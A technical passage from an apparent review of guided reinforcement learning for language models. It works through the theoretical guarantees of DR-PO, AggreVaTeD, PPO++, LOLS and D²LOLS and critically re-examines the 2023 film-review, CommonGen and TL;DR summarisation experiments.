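DR-PO needs no second model to generate text, but its dataset can't do everything a live guide can. The dataset has no continuations for unfinished texts that the learner has just generated, so there is no DR-PO counterpart to AggreVaTeD, LOLS or the first phase of D²LOLS. Its openings also stay the same throughout training, whereas a live guide can generate new ones as long as there is compute to run it.

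The version of DR-PO in the proofs differs from the one in the experiments in its optimiser too. It uses a form of natural policy gradient. From each completion it takes only the first token after the restart, together with the total reward that followed, and fits a function $Q(s,a)$ to these pairs. The new policy is then

$$\pi^{t+1}(a\mid s)\;\propto\;\pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}(a\mid s)^{\frac{\eta\lambda}{\eta\lambda+1}}\;\pi^{t}(a\mid s)^{\frac{1}{\eta\lambda+1}}\;\exp\!\Big(\frac{\eta}{\eta\lambda+1}\,Q(s,a)\Big),$$

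with $\eta$ as the step size and $\lambda$ as the strength of the KL penalty. The formula blends the SFT model with the current learner and tilts the blend towards tokens of high value. A token that the SFT model gives zero probability can never gain any, whatever its value. This procedure is closer in spirit to learning to search than the PPO version is, since it asks about one decision at a time and lets an actual completion answer. PPO trains on every token after the restart and relies on its value network to divide up the credit.

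The public repository, Cornell-RL's *Dateset Reset Policy Optimization* (2024) (the misspelling is in the original), is a fork of an existing codebase for learning to summarise from feedback, which suits a method promoted for changing little of PPO. The 2024 paper also prints the few dozen lines of Python that perform the restart. Generation starts from the bare prompt, without the opening of the human summary added to it. For the first few tokens, the code overrides the model's output so that the only possible choice is the next token of the human summary. After that the model generates freely. A sample takes the same amount of compute as in ordinary PPO, because the model still runs once for every token. This code only handles generation, so a separate part of the training code has to exclude the forced tokens from the loss, as the pseudo-code requires.

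A parameter, again called $\beta$, sets the share of answers that start this way. At $\beta=0$ the method is PPO, and the main runs used $\beta=1$. For a human summary of $n$ tokens, the snippet forces from 1 to $n-1$ of them, with every number equally likely. For a 30-token summary, that is 15 on average. In the pseudo-code, the random position can also be the beginning, where the learner has only the prompt.

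With the printed code and $\beta=1$, the learner is almost never trained on the first token of a summary, although it has to write one every time it is used. For that token it must rely on its SFT training and whatever carries over from training on later tokens. This did no visible harm, as $\beta=1$ had the highest win rate of the settings that Chang and colleagues compared, but the first word of a summary has little effect on its quality. On a task where the first few tokens commit the model to a plan, it would be safer to start some answers from the prompt alone.

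## What the theory guarantees, and on what assumptions

Nearly all the guarantees for these methods start from one identity, which expresses the difference between two policies' scores through the advantages of single tokens. For the learner and the guide it is

$$V^{\pi}-V^{\pi^g}=H\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi}}\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s)}\big[A^{\pi^g}(s,a)\big].$$

Here $V$ without a state is the average score from the bare prompts, $H$ is the length of an answer, and $d^{\pi}$ is the distribution of states the learner passes through, averaged over positions. In the LOLS paper, Chang and colleagues prove the identity using hybrid policies. In hybrid $t$, the learner writes the first $t$ tokens and the guide writes the rest, so hybrid 0 is the guide and hybrid $H$ is the learner. Consecutive hybrids differ only in which policy writes one token, and the difference between their scores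 is the advantage, under the guide, of the learner's choice at that position. Adding up all $H$ differences gives the identity.

It holds for any two policies, so one can also compare the best policy $\pi^\star$ with the learner:

$$V^{\pi^\star}-V^{\pi}=H\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi^\star}}\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi^\star(\cdot\mid s)}\big[A^{\pi}(s,a)\big].$$

The first equation requires learner roll-ins and guide roll-outs, which AggreVaTeD uses. The second requires learner roll-outs from states that the best policy would reach. Those states are unavailable, so PPO++ and DR-PO use the guide's states instead, and their guarantees depend on how well these substitute for the best policy's.

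### AggreVaTeD: better than the guide, one token at a time

At each iteration $t$, AggreVaTeD tries to increase $\ell_t$, the average guide advantage of the learner's tokens in the states the learner currently reaches. The 2023 paper by Chang and colleagues states the guarantee with two quantities. The first, $\epsilon_{\text{class}}$, is the highest average of $\ell_t$ over all iterations that any single policy in the learner's class could have achieved. The second, $\epsilon_{\text{regret}}$, is the amount by which the actual sequence of learners fell short of it. By the first identity, the learner's average lead over the guide during training is then $H(\epsilon_{\text{class}}-\epsilon_{\text{regret}})$. At least one iterate does as well as the average, so if the regret vanishes, some iterate satisfies

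$$V^{\pi^t}\;\ge\;V^{\pi^g}+H\epsilon_{\text{class}}.$$

The guide's average advantage over itself is zero, so $\epsilon_{\text{class}}$ cannot be negative if the learner's network can represent the guide. It is positive if some policy picks better next tokens than the guide. A gain of 0.002 per position over 50 tokens would add up to a lead of 0.1.

But each of those gains depends on the guide writing the rest of the answer. Suppose answers have two tokens, each X or Y, and the guide always writes X. The answer XX scores 0.5, XY scores 0.2, YX scores 0 and YY scores 1. Under the guide, starting with Y leads to YX, so Y has an advantage of −0.5 at the first position. AggreVaTeD therefore trains the learner to start with X, and the learner stays at 0.5. The learner may even have found early in training that Y should follow Y, but this doesn't help because the first token's value is based on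 the guide's continuation. With learner roll-outs, that value would reflect the learner's better continuation, and the learner could reach YY.

The regret condition is also a stronger assumption than it looks. Sun and colleagues show that gradient updates meet it, with a shortfall that shrinks like $1/\sqrt{N}$ over $N$ updates, provided that the loss is convex in the policy. This requirement holds if one can set every probability directly, since the loss is linear in the probabilities. But the loss is not convex in the weights of a neural network, and Chang and colleagues assume vanishing regret without showing that PPO updates achieve it.

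Finite data make things worse. Ross and Bagnell work out a version of AggreVaTe that explores actions uniformly at random and fits a regression to the guide's cost-to-go. The extra cost in their bound includes a term

$$2\sqrt{|A|}\;T\sqrt{\hat\epsilon_{\text{class}}},$$

where $|A|$ is the number of actions, $T$ the number of decisions and $\hat\epsilon_{\text{class}}$ the excess error of the best available regression. With 50,000 tokens, 50 decisions and an error of only 0.0001, this term is about 224. The total cost of an answer can't exceed 50 in their set-up, so for a language model the bound is empty, whatever the method does in practice.

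A good guide can reduce the amount of search needed. Sun and colleagues construct a decision problem where imitation needs exponentially fewer samples than any reinforcement learning algorithm. For example, suppose a tree has 20 two-way forks and a reward at only one of its roughly one million endings. A learner using trial and error has to find that ending by chance. With a guide that knows the way, the learner can find out which branch to take at each fork, so 20 comparisons are enough. However, their argument is about near-optimal guides, and an SFT model is hardly that good.

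### PPO++: how much the guide has to cover

Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, motivate restarts with a chain of 50 states in which two of the three actions lead away from the goal. A policy that acts at random needs about $10^{15}$ steps to reach the goal. Until then, the estimated policy gradient is zero, which is close to the true gradient's magnitude but gives no direction for improving the policy. They propose a restart distribution, which lets training start from other states, preferably ones that a good policy would visit.

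Chang and colleagues take the PPO++ guarantee from this work. Suppose half of the answers start from the guide's partial texts ($\beta=1/2$). Suppose also that training has reached a point where the best single-token change is worth at most $\epsilon$, on average over the states in training. Then

$$V^{\pi^t}\;\ge\;V^{\pi^\star}-O\!\left(H^2\,\max_s\frac{d^{\pi^\star}(s)}{d^{\pi^g}(s)}\;\epsilon\right).$$

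The proof starts from the second identity. The learner's shortfall is at most $H$ times the average gain from the best single-token change, but this average is over the best policy's states, while $\epsilon$ is an average over the states in training. Switching between these averages multiplies the bound by at most the largest ratio between a state's probabilities under the two distributions. The bound gains a second factor of $H$ because a restart state is only one of up to $H$ states in its run, and a factor of 2 because only half of the runs use the guide.

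PPO++ can therefore compete with the best policy, while AggreVaTeD competes with the guide. The stronger guarantee for PPO++ depends on the ratio. *Reinforcement Learning Reductions Analysis*, a web page that lists proofs of this kind, describes the 2002 result as needing "an oracle to the optimal state distribution".

Suppose a good answer needs 20 particular tokens and the guide gives each a probability of 0.5. The best policy writes all 20 every time, while the guide does so once in $2^{20}$ attempts, so the ratio of their probabilities is about a million. For a 50-token answer, the factor in front of $\epsilon$ is then $2\times 50^2\times 2^{20}$, or about 5 billion. To guarantee that the learner is within 0.1 of the best policy, $\epsilon$, the remaining single-token gain, would have to be below $2\times10^{-11}$. Kakade and Langford's theorem on policy improvement guarantees progress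 only in proportion to the square of that gain, so its bound on the number of updates would exceed $10^{20}$. If the guide gave each token a probability of 0.9 instead, the ratio would be about 8.

These figures are too pessimistic for tasks like summarization, because the ratio is computed over exact token strings and many wordings of a summary are equally good. The same proof works for any target policy in place of $\pi^\star$, so one can get a far better bound by choosing a slightly worse target that is closer to the guide. This does not help when only one specific chain of steps leads to the reward. If the guide is also the learner's starting model, using it does not raise the chance of finding the reward at first. When the guide writes 10 of the 20 tokens and the learner writes the other 10, the chance is still one in a million.

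A theorem in the LOLS paper seems to contradict all this. With guide roll-ins, it shows, a learner can do perfectly on its training examples and still end up much worse than the guide. In the counterexample, one wrong choice leads to a state that the guide never enters. Roll-outs pass through this state, but LOLS-style training creates examples only in states the roll-in has reached, so the learner never trains there. PPO++ avoids this problem because PPO trains on every token the learner writes after a restart. PPO++ also starts some answers from the bare prompt.

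Chang and colleagues give no theorem comparing PPO++ with PPO to support their remark that PPO++ will "never underperform" PPO. Kakade and Langford warn that if the class of policies is restricted, the one that scores best from the restart distribution may do badly from the real starting states. For example, a learner might have to choose whether to end its answers with A or B, without being able to make the choice depend on the opening. After its own openings, A scores 0.6 and B scores 0.4. After the guide's openings, A scores 0 and B scores 1. PPO learns A and scores 0.6. With $\beta=0.6$, the value in the summarisation runs, the averages in PPO++ training are 0.24 for A and 0.76 for B, so the learner settles on B and scores 0.4 in use. It also settles on B at $\beta=0.2$, where the averages are 0.48 for A and 0.52 for B.

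A large model can usually tell openings apart, so this may be rare. In the film-review experiment, the two methods tied on the reward, and PPO++ was worse on one fluency measure, but by much less than the variation between runs. The word "never" in the remark is too strong, though these results are compatible with it as a rule of thumb.

### LOLS, D²LOLS and advantages that cancel

The 2015 guarantee for LOLS combines two kinds of shortfall. With $J$ for expected cost, so that lower is better, and $\bar\pi$ for a policy picked at random from those produced in training, it says

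$$\beta\big(J(\bar\pi)-J(\pi^g)\big)+(1-\beta)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(J(\bar\pi)-\min_{\pi\in\Pi}\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^t_{\bar\pi}}\big[Q^{\bar\pi}(s,\pi)\big]\Big)\;\le\;T\delta_N.$$

The first part is how far the learner falls short of the guide. The second is how much the learner could still gain by changing one decision, summed over the positions $t$. If the right-hand side is small, a learner that could still gain a lot from such changes must already be far ahead of the guide. The result is therefore useful even when the guide is poor, unlike the earlier guarantees.

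Unfortunately, $\delta_N$ need not go to zero with unlimited data, or even with a learner that can represent every policy. It compares the learner's choice with the best action under the guide and the best action under the learner, each picked separately, and a single action has to serve for both. In their 2023 paper, Chang and colleagues write the condition for LOLS to work as

$$\Big|\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^\pi}\big[\max_a A^{\pi^g}(s,a)+\max_a A^{\pi}(s,a)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^\pi}\max_a\big[A^{\pi^g}(s,a)+A^{\pi}(s,a)\big]\Big|\le\varepsilon$$

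for every policy $\pi$. Take two actions with advantages $(+1,-1)$ under the guide and $(-1,+1)$ under the learner. The separate maxima add up to 2. The summed advantages are $(0,0)$, so their maximum is 0 and the gap is 2. An equal mixture gives the learner no reason to move, although AggreVaTeD would push it towards the first action and PPO towards the second.

Chang and colleagues proved in 2015 that making both shortfalls small separately can take very long. They describe each policy by a string of $T$ bits, one per decision, and let an algorithm move only to policies that differ in one bit. For some cost functions, the algorithm needs on the order of $2^T$ updates to reach a policy that no single change improves, even if it knows the exact cost of every neighbouring policy. With 20 decisions, that is about a million updates. The construction doesn't work for some losses, including a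 simple count of wrong labels.

D²LOLS avoids the cancellation because it never adds the two advantages. Chang and colleagues say that at convergence the learner is at least as good as the guide and no single-token change would improve it much. This guarantee places no condition on the gap, but it assumes that the second phase improves the policy at every step, as conservative policy iteration and TRPO (trust region policy optimisation, the forerunner of PPO) do in theory. The experiments used PPO, which also keeps its updates small, but the proof does not cover it.

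I would put less weight on the first half of that guarantee than the paper does.

Conservative policy iteration improves the average score from the restart distribution at every step. The score from bare prompts, which is what matters in use, can still fall, even below the guide's. If the learner starts as a copy of the guide, any method that improved the score from bare prompts at every step would keep the learner at least as good as the guide, with or without an AggreVaTeD phase.

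### DR-PO: a guarantee that includes the reward model

The results so far take the reward as given. For DR-PO, Chang and colleagues also account for errors in the reward model, and measure the outcome by people's true preferences $r^\star$. With high probability, the policy $\hat\pi$ that DR-PO returns falls short of a target policy $\pi^\star$ by at most

$$\underbrace{\big(\sqrt{C_{\text{TR}}}+\sqrt{C_{\text{SFT}}}\big)\,\epsilon_{\text{MLE}}}_{\text{reward model}}+\underbrace{2H\sqrt{C_{\text{ST}}}\;\epsilon_{\text{eval}}}_{\text{value estimates}}+\underbrace{\frac{2H^{3/2}r_{\max}\log C_{\text{ST}}}{\sqrt{T}}+\lambda H\log C_{\text{ST}}}_{\text{optimisation}}.$$

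The first error comes from fitting the reward model to a limited number of comparisons, and the second from estimating the learner's values from a limited number of completions. The third remains because training stops after $T$ iterations and a KL penalty of strength $\lambda$ limits how far the learner can move. The largest possible reward is $r_{\max}$.

The three constants $C$ measure coverage. $C_{\text{TR}}$ is the largest ratio between the probability of a complete answer under the target policy and under the SFT model. $C_{\text{ST}}$ is the same ratio for a partial answer and its next token. $C_{\text{SFT}}$ replaces the target policy with any policy the learner might become during training. The theorem also assumes that the reward models one could fit include the true reward, and that the value functions one could fit include the learner's true values at every iteration.

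The proof again uses the second identity. Completions from the SFT model's states give value estimates that are accurate in those states, and coverage extends this accuracy to the target's states. Each update then brings the learner closer to the target, up to the estimation errors. The learner begins as the SFT model, so its initial distance from the target is at most of order $H\log C_{\text{ST}}$. The last step replaces the learned reward with the true reward on both the target's answers and the learner's.

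The coverage ratio loosens this bound less than it loosens the PPO++ bound. In the example with 20 tokens at probability 0.5, the ratio of a million enters the value term as its square root, 1,024, and the optimisation term as its logarithm, about 14. With that ratio, an error of 0.1, answers of 50 tokens and a maximum reward of 1, the paper's formula still requires about $2.6\times10^{11}$ texts from the SFT model, before a logarithmic factor. If the 20 tokens each had probability 0.9, it would require two million. Both figures look too low, because the detailed proof divides the texts among the $T$ iterations. Each value estimate therefore uses only $1/T$ of them, which adds a factor of $\sqrt{T}$ that the theorem in the main text omits. With this factor, the number of texts required grows like $1/\epsilon^4$ in the target error $\epsilon$, not like $1/\epsilon^2$ as the paper states.

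$C_{\text{SFT}}$ is a bigger problem. It depends on how far the learner may drift from the SFT model, and the proof only limits the KL divergence in each state to $Tr_{\max}/\lambda$. In the example, this limit is above $10^{15}$ at the recommended settings. A divergence of 25 is enough to put all probability on a token that the SFT model would choose once in 70 billion times. The limit therefore excludes nothing, and the SFT model has to cover practically any answer it could conceivably write. In the appendix, Chang and colleagues replace the raw probability ratios with a measure of how much larger the reward model's error can be on the learner's answers than on the SFT model's. This number may be modest if the reward model generalises well, but nobody knows it in advance, and reward models tend to fail on unfamiliar text, which is why RLHF has a KL penalty.

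The theorem covers natural policy gradient with restarts from SFT samples, whereas the experiments used PPO with human-written openings. In the theorem's detailed version, half of the time the SFT model also picks the first token after the restart, and the final policy is chosen at random from all iterates. Chang and colleagues regard PPO as a heuristic approximation to natural policy gradient, so the theorem supports the idea of restarting from covered states more than the tested method.

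### When plain imitation is enough

Learning to search began with the fear that small errors compound, up to $T^2\epsilon$ mistakes in the worst case, if a learner trains only on someone else's prefixes. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that this fear is often misplaced. They study behaviour cloning, which is supervised learning on an expert's recorded runs, with the logarithmic loss that language models use for next-token prediction. For an expert that always acts the same way in the same state, the learner's expected reward falls short of the expert's by at most

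$$8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n},$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. Here $R$ is the largest possible total reward, $|\Pi|$ the number of policies the learner can choose from and $n$ the number of recorded runs. The length of a run does not appear.

Foster and colleagues analyse the probability that the learner and expert disagree anywhere in a run, whereas the older analysis counted errors per step and assumed that each could lose all the reward remaining in the run. Until the first disagreement, the learner and expert are in the same states, so this probability is the same whichever of them is acting. Accuracy on the expert's runs therefore carries over to the learner's own. A run with a disagreement loses at most $R$ in reward, however early the disagreement occurs.

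For an expert that acts at random, as a language model does when it samples, the error shrinks only like $1/\sqrt{n}$, but it still doesn't depend directly on length. RLHF fits the conditions fairly well, since it gives each answer one bounded score and uses one network for all positions. The learner must also be able to represent the expert, and this condition needs more care. Foster and colleagues prove that, when it holds, no interactive method can improve on these rates for all classes of policies. So compounding error alone is a weak reason to use interactive guidance from an SFT model with the same architecture as the learner. The result does not address the other reason, which is to use a reward to outperform the guide.

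The experiments by Foster and colleagues are mostly consistent with the theory. On simulated walking and an Atari game, lengthening the runs from 50 to 500 steps did not increase the gap between the learned policy and the expert. On the task closest to language, where a small transformer completes strings of brackets, the gap did grow with length. They attribute this to longer strings needing a more complex policy, and a rough measure of the expert network's complexity also rose with length.

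When the learner cannot represent the expert, however, next-token training can pick a model much worse than the best one available, as Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) show in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*. They measure error by the squared Hellinger distance between distributions over whole texts. If the best model in the class has error $\varepsilon^2$, next-token training may produce a model with error of order $\varepsilon^2H$, where $H$ is the number of tokens in a text. With $\varepsilon^2=0.001$ and $H=100$, that is of order 0.1. The data contain enough information to avoid this growth, but the known general method requires an impractical optimisation. No training objective that sums a loss over tokens avoids it, and the paper explicitly includes the objectives of interactive imitation in this result. A guide that only corrects the learner's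 next token, as in DAgger, therefore does not remove the problem in general.

Foster and colleagues find a real benefit from guide roll-outs, which provide more than corrections. They construct two-step problems in which the expert's first move is so complicated that imitating it takes a huge number of runs, while the value of the second move is simple to learn. AggreVaTe solves these from a handful of episodes, but pure imitation does not, even when the records include the expert's advantages for every recorded action, because the records lack the states that the learner's own first moves lead to. Foster and colleagues call these examples somewhat contrived. A small learner with a much larger guide would come closest to them, since the small model cannot copy the large one. But $\epsilon_{\text{class}}$ can also be negative in that case, because the large model may be able to finish openings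 that the small one cannot.

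## The 2023 experiments against PPO

Chang and colleagues published two versions of their 2023 paper, one in June and one in November. Both compare RLGF with PPO on film reviews and CommonGen, and the November version adds summarisation. On film reviews, PPO was far behind PPO++ and D²LOLS in the June version but level with them in the November version.

The film reviews come from the IMDB dataset. GPT-2 receives up to 64 tokens of a real review and adds 48 of its own. The continuation should be positive even if the review starts negatively, and the classifier's score ranges from 0 to 1. In CommonGen, T5-base writes a sentence of at most 20 tokens from a prompt of three to five words, such as "dress", "perform" and "stage". The reward combines CIDEr-D, which measures shared phrases with human-written sentences, and SPICE, which compares the objects and relations that the sentences describe.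 In TL;DR, the summarisation task, GPT-J summarises Reddit posts. Of the three tasks, only this one has a reward that comes from human preferences.

In the main experiments, the SFT guide generated text with nucleus sampling, which leaves out the least likely tokens. Chang and colleagues argue that using the SFT model as the guide makes the comparison with PPO fair, because PPO already needs that model for the KL penalty, so the guided methods require no extra model or data. All methods used the PPO baseline's learning rate, batch size and similar settings, which if anything favours PPO.

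The argument covers models and data but not computation. The SFT model needs only one pass over a finished text to compute the KL penalty, but it needs one pass per token to write a text. The guided methods also have two settings that PPO lacks, $\beta$ and $\alpha$. Some of their values differ between tasks, which suggests some tuning that had no equivalent for PPO.

### Film reviews in June: a clear lead for the guide

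In the June experiment, the learner was pretrained GPT-2 without fine-tuning, and the guide was GPT-2 after supervised fine-tuning on positive reviews. The average sentiment score was 0.737 for PPO, 0.788 for AggreVaTeD, 0.887 for PPO++ and 0.896 for D²LOLS.

An appendix adds runs from two other starting points. In one, the learner first had the same kind of supervised training as the guide. In the other, it first trained with AggreVaTeD. With the main results, they form a small grid:

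| Learner's starting point | PPO | PPO++ |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained GPT-2 | 0.737 | 0.887 |
| After supervised training | 0.767 | 0.883 |
| After AggreVaTeD | 0.863 | 0.896 |

The bottom right cell is D²LOLS. PPO is PPO++ with $\beta=0$, so the columns also show the effect of the mixing rate. The guide begins none of the answers in the left column and about a fifth of them in the right. From a pretrained or supervised start, the higher mixing rate adds 0.12 to 0.15. The standard deviations in the lower two rows are between 0.007 and 0.018, so random variation between runs is unlikely to explain the increase.

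The guide generated surprisingly little text given the size of its effect. Training lasted 128,000 steps. If each step is one generated token, training covered about 2,700 reviews, and the guide began roughly 530 of them.

An AggreVaTeD phase also raises plain PPO from 0.737 to 0.863. Chang and colleagues present it as an alternative to supervised training for preparing a model for reinforcement learning. The comparison is somewhat uneven because AggreVaTeD, unlike supervised training, already trains on the classifier's scores. Once PPO++ supplies the guide's openings, the AggreVaTeD phase adds only about 0.01, so the two forms of guidance seem largely to replace each other on this task.

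### GPT-3 as the guide

The June version also tested a much larger guide, GPT-3, which scored 0.77 on its own, compared with roughly 0.55 for a supervised GPT-2. If the quality of the guide's text determined how well the learner did, GPT-3 should have produced better learners.

| Method | Supervised GPT-2 as guide | GPT-3 as guide |
|---|---|---|
| PPO++ | 0.887 | 0.867 |
| AggreVaTeD | 0.788 | 0.761 |
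| D²LOLS | 0.896 | 0.879 |

All three scores were slightly lower with GPT-3. Chang and colleagues ran this test with only one seed (one random initialisation of the run), and gaps of 0.02 to 0.03 are not much larger than the variation in the June grid. The test therefore does not show that GPT-3 is a worse guide, but nothing in the results suggests that GPT-3 is a better one. PPO++ and D²LOLS still scored well above unguided PPO's 0.737.

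Coverage may explain the PPO++ result, because a guide doesn't have to score well itself to reach the states that a good policy would reach. A supervised GPT-2 that writes a positive opening half the time gives the learner plenty of positive openings to continue. GPT-3 writes them more often, but perhaps in ways that GPT-2 would rarely produce on its own.

AggreVaTeD's result is more surprising because the algorithm is designed to match its guide. It beat the supervised guide by more than 0.2 but ended just below the GPT-3 guide. Its guarantee of matching the guide does not apply to GPT-3, because GPT-2 cannot represent GPT-3's policy. GPT-3 may also be able to complete almost any opening well, in which case its completions are weak evidence of which of the learner's tokens were good.

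### Film reviews in November: PPO catches up

For the November version, Chang and colleagues started every learner from the SFT model and ran three seeds. They reported two measures of fluency alongside sentiment. Perplexity measures how improbable human reviews from the dataset are under the learner, and rises as the learner drifts from ordinary writing. Output perplexity measures how improbable the learner's own text is under a general language model. Lower values are nominally better for both.

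| Model | Sentiment | Perplexity | Output perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained GPT-2 | 0.48 ± 0.00 | 32.55 ± 0.00 | 5.64 ± 0.00 |
| SFT | 0.55 ± 0.00 | 35.67 ± 0.00 | 6.19 ± 0.00 |
| PPO | 0.97 ± 0.01 | 44.92 ± 1.78 | 3.17 ± 0.62 |
| PPO++ | 0.97 ± 0.01 | 44.83 ± 2.10 | 3.34 ± 0.80 |
| AggreVaTeD | 0.95 ± 0.03 | 52.56 ± 5.38 | 5.04 ± 2.30 |
| LOLS | 0.93 ± 0.05 | 53.30 ± 16.70 | 3.44 ± 4.96 |
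| D²LOLS | 0.97 ± 0.00 | 43.88 ± 2.37 | 2.92 ± 0.13 |

PPO improved from 0.737 in the June version to 0.97 in the November version, a larger gain than any the guide produced in June. The November PPO also beats every guided method from June.

Chang and colleagues write that PPO++ outperforms PPO on reward and perplexity in the sentiment task, and that D²LOLS outperforms PPO on every metric. But all three have the same reward to two decimals. The perplexity gap between PPO and PPO++ is 0.09, with standard deviations of about 2. D²LOLS has slightly better averages on both fluency measures, but those differences are also within the variation between runs. PPO's sentiment score was already close to the maximum of 1, so the other methods had hardly any room to improve on it.

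The table does support their preference for D²LOLS over LOLS. Adding the two advantages at every step gave a lower average reward and much less stable results than using them one after the other. One of the LOLS entries must contain an error, though. It lists an average perplexity of 3.44 with a standard deviation of 4.96, but perplexity is never below 1, so three values with that average cannot have a standard deviation above 4.23.

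Low output perplexity is also an ambiguous sign of quality. After training, most of the models write more predictable text than the original GPT-2, which could mean that their prose is cleaner or that they repeat the same few compliments. A measure of variety would help to tell these apart, but the evaluation has none. The printed sample reviews don't help either, because they are identical in both versions of the paper and so presumably come from the June models. In one, the PPO model compares a film to "some sort of cheesy 80's horror flick", which would be odd for a model that averages 0.97.

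### What changed between the versions

The two appendices list the same learning rate, batch size and number of training steps for film reviews. Three other things changed:

- The learner started from pretrained GPT-2 in June and from the SFT model in November.
- The KL coefficient was 0.1 in June and 0.001 in November.
- The November objective includes the supervised term on the dataset's own texts. The June settings list no such term.

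The supervised start is unlikely to be the main cause, because in the June grid it raised PPO by only 0.03 and did not improve PPO++.

The KL penalty is a better candidate. Suppose the learner assigns its tokens log probabilities that are on average 0.2 higher than the original model's, which adds up to 9.6 over 48 tokens. With a coefficient of 0.1, the penalty is 0.96, which would cancel almost the whole range of the sentiment score. With a coefficient of 0.001, the penalty is about 0.01.

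An earlier benchmark paper, *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022), tested this directly. It shares two authors with RLGF, and the June experiment used nearly the same PPO settings with twice as many steps. Removing the penalty raised PPO's score from 0.602 to 0.838 when training started from pretrained GPT-2, and from 0.626 to 0.796 when it started from a supervised model. Supervised training had a much smaller effect, helping slightly with the penalty and not at all without it.

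The perplexities fit this explanation too. In the benchmark, removing the penalty raised perplexity from about 34 to 42 when PPO started from the pretrained model, and from about 35 to 43 when it started from the supervised model. The November PPO's perplexity of 45 looks like that of a model trained with almost no penalty. Without the penalty, PPO in the benchmark also tended to write stock praise such as "I highly recommend this movie to all!" whatever the review was about, and the number of different word pairs in its output fell by about a third.

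The June coefficient was only a starting value, because the training code adjusted it to keep the learner's drift near a target. In the benchmark's version of this rule, each update can change the coefficient by at most 4 per cent. If the June code followed the same rule, its coefficient could not have fallen below about 0.0017 in 100 updates. That is still above the November value, so the June penalty would have been stronger throughout.

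The cause remains unclear. Without a penalty, the benchmark's PPO reached 0.84 rather than 0.97, though it trained for half as long. Neither paper isolates the effect of the supervised term. That term alone would be unlikely to teach a model to score 0.97, since the SFT model learned from the same kind of signal and scored 0.55, but it might keep a model with a weak KL penalty from degenerating. Chang and colleagues found in November that perplexity rose sharply when they relaxed the supervised term.

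They also varied the KL coefficient, and PPO and the guided methods earned similar rewards at every value. This is evidence against the KL explanation if the range included values as high as those in the June runs, although these runs included the supervised term and the June runs did not. Training PPO and PPO++ with both KL coefficients, with and without the supervised term, would distinguish the possible explanations.

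The missing experiment affects how to interpret the June result. If a strong KL penalty was holding PPO back in June, guide openings may be useful mainly when the learner has to stay close to its original model, as is common in RLHF. If PPO was just poorly configured, the guide made up for a problem that ordinary tuning also fixes.

### CommonGen: small differences and harder prompts

CommonGen is a harder task for reinforcement learning that starts from a raw pretrained model. In the 2022 benchmark, a model without supervised training learned to repeat parts of its input. Starting from a supervised model largely prevented this, and the November RLGF experiments did so. Chang and colleagues ran three seeds per method.

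| Model | CIDEr-D | SPICE |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained T5 | 6.02 ± 0.55 | 15.02 ± 0.40 |
| SFT | 14.32 ± 0.15 | 31.73 ± 0.34 |
| PPO | 16.91 ± 0.29 | 32.61 ± 0.06 |
| PPO++ | 16.94 ± 0.53 | 32.75 ± 0.21 |
| AggreVaTeD | 16.90 ± 0.09 | 32.44 ± 0.02 |
| LOLS | 16.91 ± 0.22 | 32.80 ± 0.20 |
| D²LOLS | 16.96 ± 0.18 | 32.83 ± 0.09 |

All five reinforcement learning methods raised CIDEr-D by about 2.6 points over the SFT model, with no visible difference between them. Their averages lie within 0.06 of each other, while the standard deviations go up to 0.53.

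The evidence for D²LOLS is slightly stronger on SPICE. It scored 0.22 higher than PPO, which is more than the variation between runs and a quarter of PPO's gain over the SFT model. But AggreVaTeD scored 0.17 lower than PPO, also more than the variation, so guidance in general does not explain D²LOLS's lead. With several methods, several metrics and three runs each, one or two gaps of this size are weak evidence.

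The training settings for this task changed even more than those for film reviews. The June runs used about 66 million steps and no KL penalty. The November runs used 1.28 million steps, with a KL coefficient of 0.001 and the supervised term.

Chang and colleagues also classed three-word prompts as easy and four- or five-word prompts as hard. They write that SFT and PPO do markedly worse on hard prompts than on easy ones, and that the gap is smaller for all four guided methods and smallest for D²LOLS. The chart's caption, however, lists PPO++ with SFT among the methods with an evident gap. Only AggreVaTeD, LOLS and D²LOLS, the methods in which the guide finishes some of the sentences, have a smaller gap according to both the discussion and the caption.

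A smaller gap does not necessarily make a model better overall. If the chart and the table cover the same runs, the average CIDEr-D scores are almost identical, so a method that does much better than PPO on hard prompts must do worse on easy ones. That trade-off could still be worthwhile for someone who cares about hard prompts.

The sample sentences illustrate how loosely these metrics track good writing. For "ball", "fall" and "throw", the SFT model generated "A man throws a ball that has fallen to the ground." PPO generated "the ball falling from the throw" and D²LOLS "A man is throwing the ball after it fell." The SFT sentence is at least as natural as the others. As with the film reviews, though, the samples are the same in both versions of the paper, so they probably predate the November scores.

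### Summarisation with a learned reward

For summarisation, Chang and colleagues started from a publicly available GPT-J model with supervised training on the task. They fitted a reward model to human comparisons of summaries, and it picked the preferred summary in 70 per cent of test pairs. To save memory, they used LoRA adapters, small sets of trainable weights attached to a frozen model, for the learner, the value network and the reward model.

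The TL;DR experiments compared only PPO++ and AggreVaTeD with PPO. They did not include LOLS or D²LOLS, although the paper recommends D²LOLS as the best of the suite. Release 0.2.0 of the group's library, TRIL, likewise supports LOLS and D²LOLS for film reviews and CommonGen but not for TL;DR. All the evidence for D²LOLS therefore comes from tasks whose reward is an automatic classifier or overlap metric.

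The win rate is the share of posts for which another language model, Llama-2-13B-chat, preferred the learner's summary to the human-written reference. In the rows marked "best of 8", the model writes eight summaries of each post and the reward model selects one.

| Model | Reward | Win rate | Perplexity | Output perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained GPT-J | 1.57 | 44.12% | 14.07 | 11.51 |
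| SFT | 5.68 | 44.29% | 14.09 | 12.81 |
| PPO | 6.01 | 54.25% | 15.05 | 17.67 |
| PPO++ | 6.11 | 55.01% | 14.53 | 16.15 |
| AggreVaTeD | 5.93 | 48.98% | 14.69 | 16.41 |
| SFT, best of 8 | 5.98 | 47.60% | 14.09 | 12.86 |
| PPO, best of 8 | 6.20 | 57.53% | 14.87 | 16.53 |
| PPO++, best of 8 | 6.52 | 60.30% | 13.42 | 15.23 |
| AggreVaTeD, best of 8 | 6.11 | 54.12% | 13.53 | 15.61 |

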